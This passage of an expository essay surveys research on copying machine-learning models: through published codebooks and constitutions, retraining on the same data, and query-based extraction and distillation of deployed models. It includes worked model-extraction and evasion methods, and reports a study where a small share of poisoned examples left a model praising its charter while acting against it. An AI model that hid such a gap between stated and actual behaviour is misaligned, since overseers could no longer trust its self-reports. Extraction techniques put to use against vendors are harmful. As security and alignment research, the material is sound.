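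When three larger language models judged 20,000 sentences from other advertisements, the F1 was only 0.69 to 0.77. The larger models may have been wrong, so two people read 50 sentences that the tool had marked as skills and all three models had rejected. One agreed with the models on 44 sentences and the other on 33. The small model had learned the automatic labels almost perfectly, including many of their mistakes.

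### Giving a language model the codebook

A codebook defines a set of categories and gives human readers rules for handling borderline cases. Social scientists use them to sort news reports, speeches and party programmes. Content-moderation policies and the guidelines that search companies give their raters are much like codebooks, so experiments with codebooks give some idea of what those documents would reveal.

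In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) compared how a language model performed with only a codebook and after training on the labels as well. They used three real codebooks, for violence in Pakistan, protests in the United States, and statements in party manifestos. The definitions are often narrower than everyday usage. In the Pakistan codebook, for example, a fight between two crowds is a riot, but a crowd attacking the police is a "violent political demonstration".

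The table gives results for Mistral-7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. Each score is the average F1 across the categories, with more weight for the common ones.

| Codebook | Categories | Always choosing the commonest label | Codebook alone | Codebook and training on labels | Labelled training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 20,978 |
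| US protests | 8 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 4,710 |
| Party manifestos | 142 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 8,081 |

On the Pakistan reports, training on the labels raised the score by 29 points. Someone copying the model might not need all 20,978 labels, since training stopped improving the model's fit after about a tenth of the examples. On the protest data, using the codebook alone achieved most of the trained model's score, though neither approach scored far above always choosing the most common label.

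The gap could mean that the codebook left out information the labels contained, or that the model applied the codebook badly. Halterman and Keith tested the second explanation in several ways. In one test, they added a sentence to the codebook saying that a category did not apply to documents that mentioned an elephant, and inserted such a mention into the documents. A model that followed the instructions would change its answer only when both the sentence and the mention were present. Mistral-7B and a similar model, Llama-8B, did poorly. They also got worse when the researchers replaced category names such as "riot" with neutral codes, or swapped the names. In one comparison, Mistral-7B did better when the researchers deleted the definition and left only the name.

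These models relied largely on what they had already learned about riots and rallies. Mistral-7B labelled an event a rally because the word "rally" appeared in the first sentence, although the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. It also suggested a welfare category for a statement about school funding, although the codebook explicitly excludes education from that category. A copier who used such a model would get something close to the ordinary meaning of each label but lose the distinctions the vendor had written down.

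Newer models are much better at this. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave the same codebooks to 13 language models and three doctoral students. The test used one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies, with 100 texts per study. Nakamura and colleagues reconstructed most of the codebooks from descriptions in the articles because they didn't have the originals. The students could not discuss difficult cases or look anything up.

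The students, working from a reconstructed rule, were in much the same position as an outsider with a published one. For three of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues could compare the students' labels with those of the original coders. They found no systematic evidence that the students disagreed with the original coders more than with each other.

Nakamura and colleagues compared people and models using Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works for any number of readers. On the seven questions where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61. Every model except the oldest, another version of Mistral-7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against the students. On the other seven questions, the students' alpha fell to 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Models with public weights did about as well as the best commercial ones, so a copier wouldn't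 have to pay for a leading model.

The models mostly had trouble with the same texts as the students. On the seven questions with higher agreement, the models matched a student on about 89% of texts when the other two students agreed with each other, but on only 66% when they didn't. The overlap suggests that the wording of the text or the codebook often caused the difficulty.

The wording of a rule can matter a lot. On one of the 14 questions, whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, the students' alpha was about 0.27 with the first codebook. It rose to 0.64 after Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and advice on mixed cases. Several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the new version. Two weaker models got worse, apparently because they handled the longer instructions poorly. One of them was Qwen-2.5-7B, which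 is the same family and size as the model that missed more than half of the remote jobs in Farahat's study. Some of those misses may therefore have come from a weak model rather than an uninformative definition.

*Between the Commits* (2026) also gave a careful codebook to two AI systems, Claude and Codex, and had them sort the instructions that programmers give to coding agents. A researcher studied the cases on which the two disagreed and added clarifications to the codebook. A person then labelled 55 instructions and agreed with Claude at a kappa of 0.71 and with Codex at 0.72. In earlier work by another team, two people agreed with each other at 0.67. Fifty-five instructions are too few to show that the AI systems did better than people, but their agreement with the person was clearly in the same range.

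Published guidelines reveal more than they did a few years ago because models now follow instructions better. In 2024 a small model missed much of the content of a codebook, and the labels made up for it. Recent models can get about as much from a codebook as a careful human reader can, but they can't learn from it a decision that exists only in the vendor's labels.

Even experts find it hard to put all their decisions into a rule. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used language models to label transcripts of tutoring sessions and tried different ways of improving the codebook. When experts edited the codebook themselves, starting from a model's suggested revisions, the models matched expert labels 57.8% of the time. When experts instead labelled cases on which the models had disagreed and explained their decisions, the models matched expert labels 64.9%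 of the time. Someone copying a model might therefore learn more from a vendor's reasoned decisions on disputed cases than from a more polished version of the guidelines.

It can be hard to tell whether a remaining error comes from the model or the guideline. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) ran the Pakistan codebook on two newer models, one from the Llama family and one from Google's Gemma family. Both models confused some of the same categories, which suggests a shared cause such as the codebook or the human labels, but only one tended to confuse riots with the "other" category. Running several models on a published guideline would therefore help a copier find the passages that need interpretation.

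### Training on a published constitution

Anthropic's first constitution for its Claude models, from 2023, came fairly close to an executable rule, although documents that describe how a chatbot should behave leave more to judgement than a codebook does. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes the constitution as a set of short, precise rules that begin with words such as "please choose the response that is". The rules drew on sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Anyone could have a language model use the published rules to choose one reply from each pair, then train their own model on those choices.

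The current constitution leaves much more open. According to *Living constitutions*, it emphasises good judgement over rigid rules and includes broad values such as wisdom without specifying what they require. It also leaves Anthropic's more specific guidelines open, because the company expects them to change. An outsider now has a fuller account of what Anthropic wants, but must rely on their own model for more of the judgements needed to turn that account into labels.

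Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for other businesses, trained a small open model to follow an adapted version of this constitution without showing it the document. The model learned either from a teacher model that had access to the document or from a separate model that judged its answers. Baseten then tested whether the training carried over to a different kind of problem, noticing when a request makes no sense. The test included repaired versions of the same requests so that a model couldn't do well by rejecting everything. Early results suggested that detailed feedback and learning from its own attempts helped the model.

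A test like this shows whether a principle has had some effect on the copy, but even a very large improvement in spotting nonsense would not show how close the copy is to Claude. To measure that, someone would have to give both models the same requests and decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

*Open Character Training* (2025) took a more general approach. The researchers wrote constitutions for 11 personas and trained three small open models to adopt them, first using generated pairs of better and worse replies, then generated introspective text. Outsiders can use this method to train a model to adopt a written character. The study can't provide a fidelity figure for a commercial product, because the personas were written for the project.

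In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how much a model can learn from a document. Midtraining means training a model on ordinary-looking documents before it learns to answer users. They invented a charter for an AI clerk that assigns crews to trading voyages. The charter sets out which crews qualify and the order in which they go, starting with the crew that has had the fewest runs that year. It never mentions cost, and a short computer program could follow it perfectly.

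The researchers generated many documents about the charter and trained open models on them. They then showed the models thousands of example assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples were consistent with both following the charter and minimising cost. When the two principles later conflicted, one model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90% of the time. A version trained on documents about maximising profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents had determined which principle the model usually followed, as someone training on a published constitution would hope.

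The effect was fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk broke the charter to save money, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. When asked, it still discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as before. A copy trained on a company's constitution could likewise describe the company's principles fluently while acting on different ones, and a small part of the secret training data might be responsible for the difference.

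A second experiment is even closer to the copier's problem. The charter had seven clauses, and this time the example assignments clearly followed the charter but showed only five of the clauses at work. All the models learned those five, including models that had never read the charter. For the other two clauses, the documents made a difference, but not a reliable one:

| Model | Followed the two undemonstrated clauses without reading the charter | After reading it |
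|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

The documents contained worked examples of those two clauses. When Baines and colleagues replaced these with general descriptions, the benefit shrank. In a separate test with an invented programming language, further training on examples of some rules made the models follow the rules without examples less often. The models in these experiments learned mostly from the examples, and a company that publishes only its constitution usually leaves most of its examples unpublished.

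The setting was artificial, and the researchers ran most conditions only once. They also expect leading companies to have better methods. The other results they cite are mixed. Researchers at Anthropic found that training on documents about the company's constitution improved behaviour in situations outside the training examples, and that the improvement could survive later training. Researchers at OpenAI found that such effects tended to disappear once a model was trained to reason.

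Except in CRAML, the starting model supplied most of what the finished model could do. *Open Character Training* and Baseten both began with models that could already follow instructions, use English, do arithmetic and hold a conversation, so their constitutions only had to change how the models behaved. A rival that trained a weak open model on Anthropic's constitution would still have a weak model. Everything CRAML's random forests learned about no-poach clauses came from the rules and the passages.

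The effect of training on a document also depends on the starting model. The two models in the table were trained on text about the same charter and on the same kind of examples, but they followed the clauses that the examples didn't demonstrate at quite different rates. A copier who starts from a different model than the vendor did could therefore train on the same constitution and still get noticeably different behaviour.

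## Experiments that start from the training data

A rival might get a company's training data through a leak, a licence or a public release. It would then have the examples that a published constitution or codebook leaves out. But a model trained on the same data still gives different outputs from the original on some inputs, and several teams have measured how often.

### Training twice on the same data

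Jagielski and colleagues tested this under conditions that favour the copier. They trained a model on Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of clothing, then trained copies using the model's answers as labels. The copies had the same design and training procedure as the original. Training has two deliberate sources of randomness, the starting weights and the order of the examples, and the researchers controlled each separately. The table gives the percentage of images on which the models agreed.

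| What the copy shared with the original | Ordinary test images | Images altered to fool the original | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and order | 93.7 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Order only | 93.2 | 65.4 | 60.2 |
| Starting weights only | 93.1 | 65.3 | 59.0 |
| Neither | 93.4 | 67.1 | 60.2 |

Sharing only the order or only the starting weights did not help. Copies that shared both still gave different answers on 6% of ordinary images, because graphics processors don't round every calculation the same way each time.

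The models were right about 90% of the time. Two models with that accuracy that agree on 93.4% of images must give the same wrong label on between a third and two-thirds of the images each gets wrong. The copies had therefore picked up some of the original's peculiarities, but someone using a copy to predict a particular mistake would often be wrong. Agreement was highest on the most typical pictures of each kind of clothing and far lower on the altered images, which matter most to someone trying to evade the model.

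Text classifiers vary more. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, took RoBERTa-large, a public language model, and trained it five times on each of 13 standard tasks. They then compared every pair of runs. Four of the tasks, each with two possible answers, show the range:

| Task | Average accuracy | Average agreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
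| SST2: is this film review positive? | 95.7% | 98.1% |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 85.1% | 94.8% |
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| COPA: which cause or effect is more plausible? | 73.2% | 67.6% |

If two models each answered 73% of the COPA questions correctly and made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on 61% of the questions, so the real runs had few mistakes in common. On BoolQ, unrelated mistakes would give 75% agreement, but the runs agreed 95% of the time. The accuracy of a vendor's model is therefore a poor guide to how closely someone could copy it, even with all the training data. Runs tended to agree more on tasks with more training data, but the correlation was only 0.41.

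### Language models trained from scratch

RoBERTa-large had already learned English before these runs began, so all five copies started with most of their knowledge in common. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the whole training of five small language models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 410 million weights. They trained each model nine more times on the same 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). The runs differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and how the software grouped documents into batches.

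Benchmark scores varied little from run to run, except in two runs of the largest model in which the training error suddenly jumped. Individual answers were much less stable. On two sets of science questions, runs of the same model agreed at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, which means they gave the same answer about 62% of the time if each question has four equally popular options.

Agreement had been higher, at about 0.7, after only 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Fehlauer and colleagues, who studied the same models, attribute this early agreement to every model predicting words mainly by how common they are. Each model then learns to use the surrounding text in its own way, and the models' predictions get closer to real text but further from one another. By the end of training, the runs differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words such as "the" and "of", so a copy would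 tend to differ from the original on the words that carry most of the content.

Reruns of larger models seem to be more alike. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared which parts of a text the Pythia reruns drew on. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a run of the smallest model scored 0.78 against the average of the other nine, while runs of the two largest scored about 0.95 and 0.94. But two models can draw on the same words and still give different answers. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights three times, and its total score on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points. None of these experiments compared individual answers between runs of a model anywhere near the size of a commercial chatbot.

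A copier who learned only one of the vendor's random choices would gain little. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-weight model repeatedly and measured the standard deviation of its final error, which was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the order of the data changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Either source of randomness alone produces nearly all the variation, which fits what Jagielski and colleagues found with pictures of clothing.

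Retraining a model can change its predictions without making it more accurate. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) describes the industry's efforts to reduce this "churn" because it disrupts other software that depends on the predictions. Someone with the full data and the training procedure can probably get about as close to the original model as the vendor would by retraining it.

A model's general tendencies are easier to copy than its individual answers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) trained language models on the same instruction data with three different seeds and tested them for human-like cognitive biases. Scores varied between runs, but their averages correlated strongly with the original models' scores. Someone copying a model might therefore learn its general biases by averaging several runs, even without being able to predict its answer to a given question.

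### Rebuilding a model from an open release

Most companies that let people download their models do not release the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that the share going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Models released with their training data show how much someone could rebuild with access to everything.

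Someone copying a model needs more than its training data. *LLM360* (2023) lists seven details that developers had increasingly stopped disclosing: the data, the mixture of sources, the order of the data, the training code, the settings, and two kinds of snapshot taken during training. *Pythia* (2023) came with a script that reproduces the exact contents of every training batch, and *OLMo* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, provided similar tools and more than 500 snapshots.

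The PolyPythias runs are a direct test of such a release, because van der Wal and colleagues reused Pythia's data, code and settings. The runs reproduced the scores closely but the individual answers only moderately well. The researchers weren't complete outsiders, since the senior author, Stella Biderman, had also led the work on Pythia.

Small models take little compute to rebuild. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) reports that retraining one of its models on 500 million tokens took 10 to 11 hours on a single GPU, plus a few hours to prepare the text. It also warns that different machines won't give identical results.

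A large model costs far more to train. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data, code, logs and intermediate snapshots for models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Training the larger reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $2.75 million, which a large competitor could easily pay.

That price mostly covers applying a recipe the team had already developed on smaller models. Training on trillions of tokens of text took about 47 of the 56 days. Teaching the model to follow instructions and to reason took the other nine, and needed more trial and error. In the first part of this stage alone, the team tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights), explaining that the theory is not good enough to predict the best settings for a given model. After the release, they continued their best run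 for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which would cost about $226,000 at the same price per GPU-hour. Someone who knew the final settings could skip most of the searching.

### Choices that the data don't reveal

Marin, an open project that publishes its failures along with its results, had trouble training a larger model even though it had the data and an apparently proven recipe. The 32-billion-weight model was mostly a scaled-up version of one with 8 billion, but it became unstable after about 70,000 training steps. Marin tried limiting the size of each update, skipping bad updates and changing the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), but none of these worked for long.

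The team eliminated the instability with a small design change that keeps some of the model's internal numbers within a narrower range. The 8-billion-weight model and a trial run with 70 billion weights had both been stable without the change, so the team had no strong reason to expect to need it.

The order of the data caused another problem. Marin's software used a formula to choose which example to read at position x:

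p(x) = (a × x + b) mod N

N is the number of examples, and "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. With N = 10, a = 3 and b = 0, the examples come in the order 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5 and so on, each appearing once. But if N is a billion and a is still 3, the examples come almost in their original order, and long runs of similar documents stay together. Late in training, the error on the training data shifted abruptly although nobody had changed the mixture. Marin suspected the formula and replaced it with one that shuffles more thoroughly.

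The team had also trained on test questions by accident. They had removed a file of questions from GSM8K (school maths problems) from their data preparation, but an old copy remained on their computers. Training on these questions surprisingly lowered the model's score, because the model had learned them in one format and did badly when the test used another.

Marin restarted from an earlier snapshot with the new shuffle and cleaner maths data. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1, and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 29.3 to 42.7. The average over 19 tests rose only from 63.0 to 65.2. Because Marin changed the shuffle and the maths data together and later added some Python code, we can't tell from the comparison how much each change contributed.

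A rival who got only a vendor's text files would have to solve problems like these without the vendor's notes. But open projects now publish much of this know-how, so a stolen dataset is probably more useful than it was a few years ago.

A rival may also be able to build a comparable product from different data. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that Marin tied with Olmo 3's base model in win rate on Marin's own set of tests. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, the two models scored nearly the same on general question answering (80.3 for Marin, 79.8 for Olmo), but Olmo was clearly ahead in maths (61.9 to 49.3) and in programming. Olmo's developers had put particular effort into data for those two subjects. Their later reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 96.2 on the maths benchmark MATH, compared with 95.4 for Qwen 3, a model of the same size whose training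 data are secret. Qwen 3 led by 67.3 to 57.5 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. These scores measure accuracy on the tasks, not fidelity (how closely one model's outputs match another's).

### When a few hundred examples are enough

A copier who starts with a strong model may need very little of the vendor's data. *LIMO* (2025) trained a language model on 817 maths problems with detailed solutions. The model scored 94.8% on MATH and 57.1% on AIME, a hard American school competition. It did better than earlier models trained on about a hundred times as many examples.

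Most of the mathematical knowledge LIMO used was already in its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which scored 80.2% on MATH and 15.7% on AIME when Ettinger and colleagues tested it. The test conditions weren't identical, so the comparison with LIMO is rough, but the 817 examples seem to have taught the model to reason at greater length with what it knew. *LIMO* also credits the starting model's mathematical knowledge. The jump on AIME is larger than on MATH, but the 2024 competition had only 30 problems, so it amounts to about 12 more correct answers. Hugging Face needed 64 attempts at each AIME problem to get a reliable score for *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, a model trained on 350,000 solutions written by another model.

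It's hard to work out how much the starting model already knew when its training data are secret. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the data may include the test questions. Some researchers have found that rewarding such a model at random improved its scores as much as rewarding correct answers. In that case, the later training can't have taught it much maths. Some versions of Olmo 3 are designed to avoid this problem. Their data are public at every stage, and the team removed overlaps with the earlier data from a later training set.

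A small, carefully chosen dataset can put a vendor at risk because it may be worth more to a rival than a large one, and a file of 817 worked solutions is easy to copy or leak. But the file would be of little use to a rival whose model had never learned the mathematics.

### Inputs without the labels

In classification, a copier might obtain the training inputs without their labels. This can't happen in the pretraining of a language model, because the correct answer at each point is the next word in the text. Jagielski and colleagues tested the classification case on two collections of small images, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (ten categories of animals and vehicles). They gave the copier all the training images but let it get the original model's labels for only some of them.

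One kind of copy learned only from the labelled images. The other used MixMatch, in which the model also guesses labels for the remaining images and trains on those guesses. The table shows how often each copy gave the same answer as the original.

| Images | Labels obtained | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images too |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 250 | 79.5% | 96.4% |
| House numbers | 4,000 | 94.7% | 97.6% |
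| Animals and vehicles | 250 | 53.6% | 88.8% |
| Animals and vehicles | 4,000 | 87.4% | 94.0% |

The original house-number model was trained on 73,257 labelled images. A copy given labels for a third of one percent of those images matched the original 96% of the time. On both collections, 250 labels plus the unlabelled images worked better than 4,000 labels alone. A vendor that guards its labels but lets the inputs leak may therefore be protecting the less valuable part of its training data.

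The result depends on how easy the labels are to guess. Pictures of sevens look alike, so one label helps with many images. A rule such as "a crowd attacking the police is a demonstration, not a riot" separates events that may look very similar, so someone copying the model would probably need more labels to find the boundary.

A larger experiment compared the value of more inputs with the value of the original's own labels. The original was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures that the copier never saw. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies on ImageNet, a public collection of 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, using either its public labels or the original's answers. These are the fidelity scores for the larger of two designs:

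| Source of the labels | A tenth of the images | All the images |
|---|---|---|
| Public labels | 85.0% | 95.1% |
| The original's answers | 86.4% | 96.2% |

Training on ten times as many images raised the score by about ten points, while adding the original model's outputs raised it by just over one. The scores are based on a model's five best guesses instead of only its first, so the copies look closer to the original than they would in ordinary use. Even so, a copier with public images and public labels could reach most of the original's score without the vendor's data or any access to its model. This works only when the public labels record the same thing about each image as the vendor's labels do.

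None of these image experiments included a copy labelled from a written rule, so they can't show whether a rule could have replaced the labels. Halterman and Keith's codebook study allows that comparison. Labelled examples raised the score by 7 to 29 points over the codebook alone, though newer models would probably gain less.

### Instructions that shape the inputs

Published instructions can also reveal patterns in the inputs. Paid workers write the questions in many test collections for language models, after reading a short description and a few examples. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied the instructions for 14 such collections. On average, 73% of the examples in a set of instructions shared one pattern of wording, and about 60% of the questions workers wrote had the same pattern.

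In one collection about the duration of events, every example in the instructions used "how long", and so did 88% of the questions, though the workers could have asked "for how much time" or "what is the duration of". In another collection, Quoref, about a third of the examples asked for a name with a phrase such as "what is the name", and the workers used that pattern in more than half of their questions. Parmar and colleagues compared questions written with and without examples for these two collections and found that the main pattern was much less common when workers saw no examples. The examples had therefore influenced the workers, and the pattern didn't come from the subject alone.

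An outsider who reads such instructions can guess what much of the secret data looks like and write similar questions, but those questions would be a biased sample. Parmar and colleagues measured how much harm that bias does. They trained some models only on questions that followed the main pattern and others on all the questions, then tested both groups on questions that did and didn't follow the pattern. The table gives the average F1 for the smaller models on seven collections.

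| Training questions | Score on questions with the pattern | Score on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with the pattern | 55.9 | 42.2 |
| All | 56.4 | 52.4 |

Adding the training questions without the pattern made almost no difference to the score on test questions with it, but raised the score on the others by ten points. The full training set was also larger, but if size had been the main reason, both scores should have risen. The effect was strongest on DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic in which many questions begin "how many yards" or "how many touchdowns". A model trained only on questions of that type scored 31.8 on the rest, while one trained on all the questions scored 78.9.

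Training only on the pattern left a smaller gap for the larger model. On the six collections where Parmar and colleagues tried both sizes, the gap was 8.6 points for the smaller model and 4.5 for the larger one, probably because the larger model had learned more before it was trained on the questions. A copier who has only a narrow sample of the vendor's inputs can therefore partly compensate with a better starting model.

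Parmar and colleagues did not build a model from the instructions alone, so their results don't show how close an outsider could get that way. The bias they found also depends on workers writing the inputs. Hansen and colleagues took their passages from real job advertisements, so their instructions couldn't affect the passages' wording.

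## Copying a deployed model through its answers

Some of the copies in Jagielski and colleagues' image experiments learned from labels that the original model supplied. Anyone who can query a deployed model can collect such labels by sending in inputs of their choice and recording the answers, so they don't need the vendor's labelling rules or training data. The answers also reflect how the vendor interpreted the rules, including any mistakes, which someone working from a published guideline would have to guess.

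A vendor can't completely prevent copying through a model's answers, because customers pay for those answers. In its search case, Google likewise objected that rivals could use its results to distil its rankings. Queries can also extract memorised training text or hidden instructions, but someone can copy the model without either.

### Solving for the weights

With the simplest models, a copier can work out the weights exactly. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how to do this for logistic regression, an old and still common kind of classifier. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant (the bias), and turns the total into a probability. With two inputs, the total is

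t = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and the probability is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). Turning the second formula round gives t = ln(p / (1 − p)), so every probability reveals a total.

A filter for remote jobs might use only how often an advertisement contains "remote" (x₁) and how often it contains "depot" (x₂). Someone copying the filter knows the formula but not the weights or the bias, and sends three queries.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Answer p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What follows |
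|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | w₂ = −1 |

The copier now has the whole model, so the copy will give the same answer as the original on every possible input. For an advertisement with "remote" three times and "depot" once, the copier can calculate the total of 2 and the probability of 0.881 without asking the vendor.

A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns and can be copied with d + 1 queries, as long as the queries are different enough from one another. Tramèr and colleagues tried this and related methods on the prediction services of Amazon and BigML, using models they had trained in their own accounts in place of a victim's. Copying a model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Copying a decision tree built from a survey about steak took the most queries, 4,013 over 35 minutes. BigML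 charged between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 queries, so even that copy would have cost about $20 at most.

Decision trees have no equation to solve, so Tramèr and colleagues used the probabilities to identify a tree's branches. Two inputs that got exactly the same unusual probability had probably reached the same branch, and the researchers could map the tree by changing one feature of an input at a time.

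A service can make copying harder by giving less precise answers. If it rounded 0.731 to 0.7, a copier who already knew the bias would know only that w₁ was between 0.62 and 1.10. If it returned only yes or no, weights of 1 and −1 would be indistinguishable from weights of 2 and −2, since both pairs give a yes for the same advertisements. But a copier who only wants the labels could use either pair. Tramèr and colleagues built copies from labels alone that matched several kinds of model on over 99% of possible inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

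Many people who copy a model wouldn't try to match it exactly. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) points out that vendors may retune their models daily, so an exact copy could be out of date by the next day.

### Networks too large to solve

Each query to the logistic model gives a linear equation in its weights. In a neural network, each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so the weights multiply one another and the equations are not linear.

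Cryptographers have still recovered the weights of small networks. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a network's 100,000 weights almost exactly, using about three million queries, or 30 per weight. At that rate, DistilBERT's 66 million weights would take two billion queries. The attack also relies on feeding in arbitrary numbers, whereas a text model accepts only words. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2025), Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues extracted nearly a million weights from an image classifier that returned only labels, but commercial language models have thousands of times as many weights.

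Most people who want a copy of a large model therefore give up on recovering its weights and train a substitute on its answers. This requires inputs, which some early work tried to generate instead of collecting real ones. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, started with a small set of handwritten digits and trained a rough copy of a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. They made new images by altering existing ones in the directions that changed the copy's answers most, asked MetaMind's classifier to label them, and trained the copy again.

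After training on 6,400 synthetic images, the copy classified about 81% of digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the original. It was a poor product, but when Papernot and colleagues altered images to fool it, 84% of them also fooled the original. Jagielski and colleagues found that such attacks are more reliable when the copy's answers match the original's more closely, but an evader can evidently often succeed with a mediocre copy.

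Copying a model without real inputs takes far more queries when the task is harder. In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021), Truong, Maini and colleagues used only artificial images to copy a classifier of the CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles. Their copy reached 92% of the original's accuracy after 20 million queries. Jagielski and colleagues' copy, which had the real unlabelled images, agreed with its original 89% of the time after 250 queries. The two experiments used different originals and different measures, but the gap is large enough to conclude that suitable inputs greatly reduce the number of queries a copier needs.

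For text, a copier can use a public language model in place of most of those inputs. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2020) copied classifiers and question-answering systems built on BERT. Their copies also started from BERT, which was already trained on English text, so they had to learn only the task. On a standard test of answering questions about a passage, the original had an F1 of 90.6. A copy trained on its answers to strings of random words scored 79.1, and one trained on its answers about ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs scored 86.1. Krishna and colleagues estimated that the queries cost about $115.

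### One layer of a commercial language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) returned to exact recovery in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, but targeted only the last layer. A language model's earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of h numbers. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries.

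If h were 2, each of the 100,000 scores would be a weighted sum of the same two numbers, so the score list for any third prompt would be a mixture of the lists for the first two. In general, a copier can find h by collecting lists from different prompts until every new list is a mixture of the first h. The lists also determine the layer's weights, apart from an unknown change of coordinates that the rest of the model would cancel out.

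The researchers recovered the last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found h for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. The attack depended on the service returning probabilities and letting users adjust the scores of individual tokens. OpenAI and Google restricted those features after the researchers warned them.

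Nearly everything a language model can do depends on the layers before the last one, so recovering the last layer alone doesn't reproduce the model. In *Clone What You Can't Steal* (2025), Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues combined the two approaches by recovering a last layer with fewer than 10,000 queries and then training the layers underneath by distillation. Their copy's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 7.3% higher than the original's. The original was a small six-layer model, so it's unclear whether the method would be useful against a commercial one.

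### Style and ability

Distillation can produce a copy that sounds much better than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion weights on conversations with ChatGPT. Paid raters judged about 70% of the copies' replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the copies barely outperformed the models they started from on tests of factual knowledge and coding, and adding more conversations didn't help. The copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout, and the raters had trouble noticing their errors.

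The same study found, however, that imitation could transfer an ability if the examples concentrated on it. Gudibande and colleagues trained the 13-billion-weight model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one kind of factual question, and its score on a test of such questions rose from 20 to 27, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. Training on general conversations had lowered the model's score to 15.

Reasoning models made this much more effective, because their answers can include the working. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reported these scores on the 2024 AIME, the school mathematics competition that the LIMO researchers also used:

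| Model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% |
| 32-billion-weight model trained on R1's examples | 72.6% |
| The same base model trained by trial and error instead | 47.0% |
| 1.5-billion-weight model trained on R1's examples | 28.9% |

The student with 32 billion weights performed nearly as well as its teacher and much better than it would have if trained by practice alone. The smallest student, trained on the same examples, performed less than half as well, so Gudibande and colleagues were right that copying a model requires a strong starting model.

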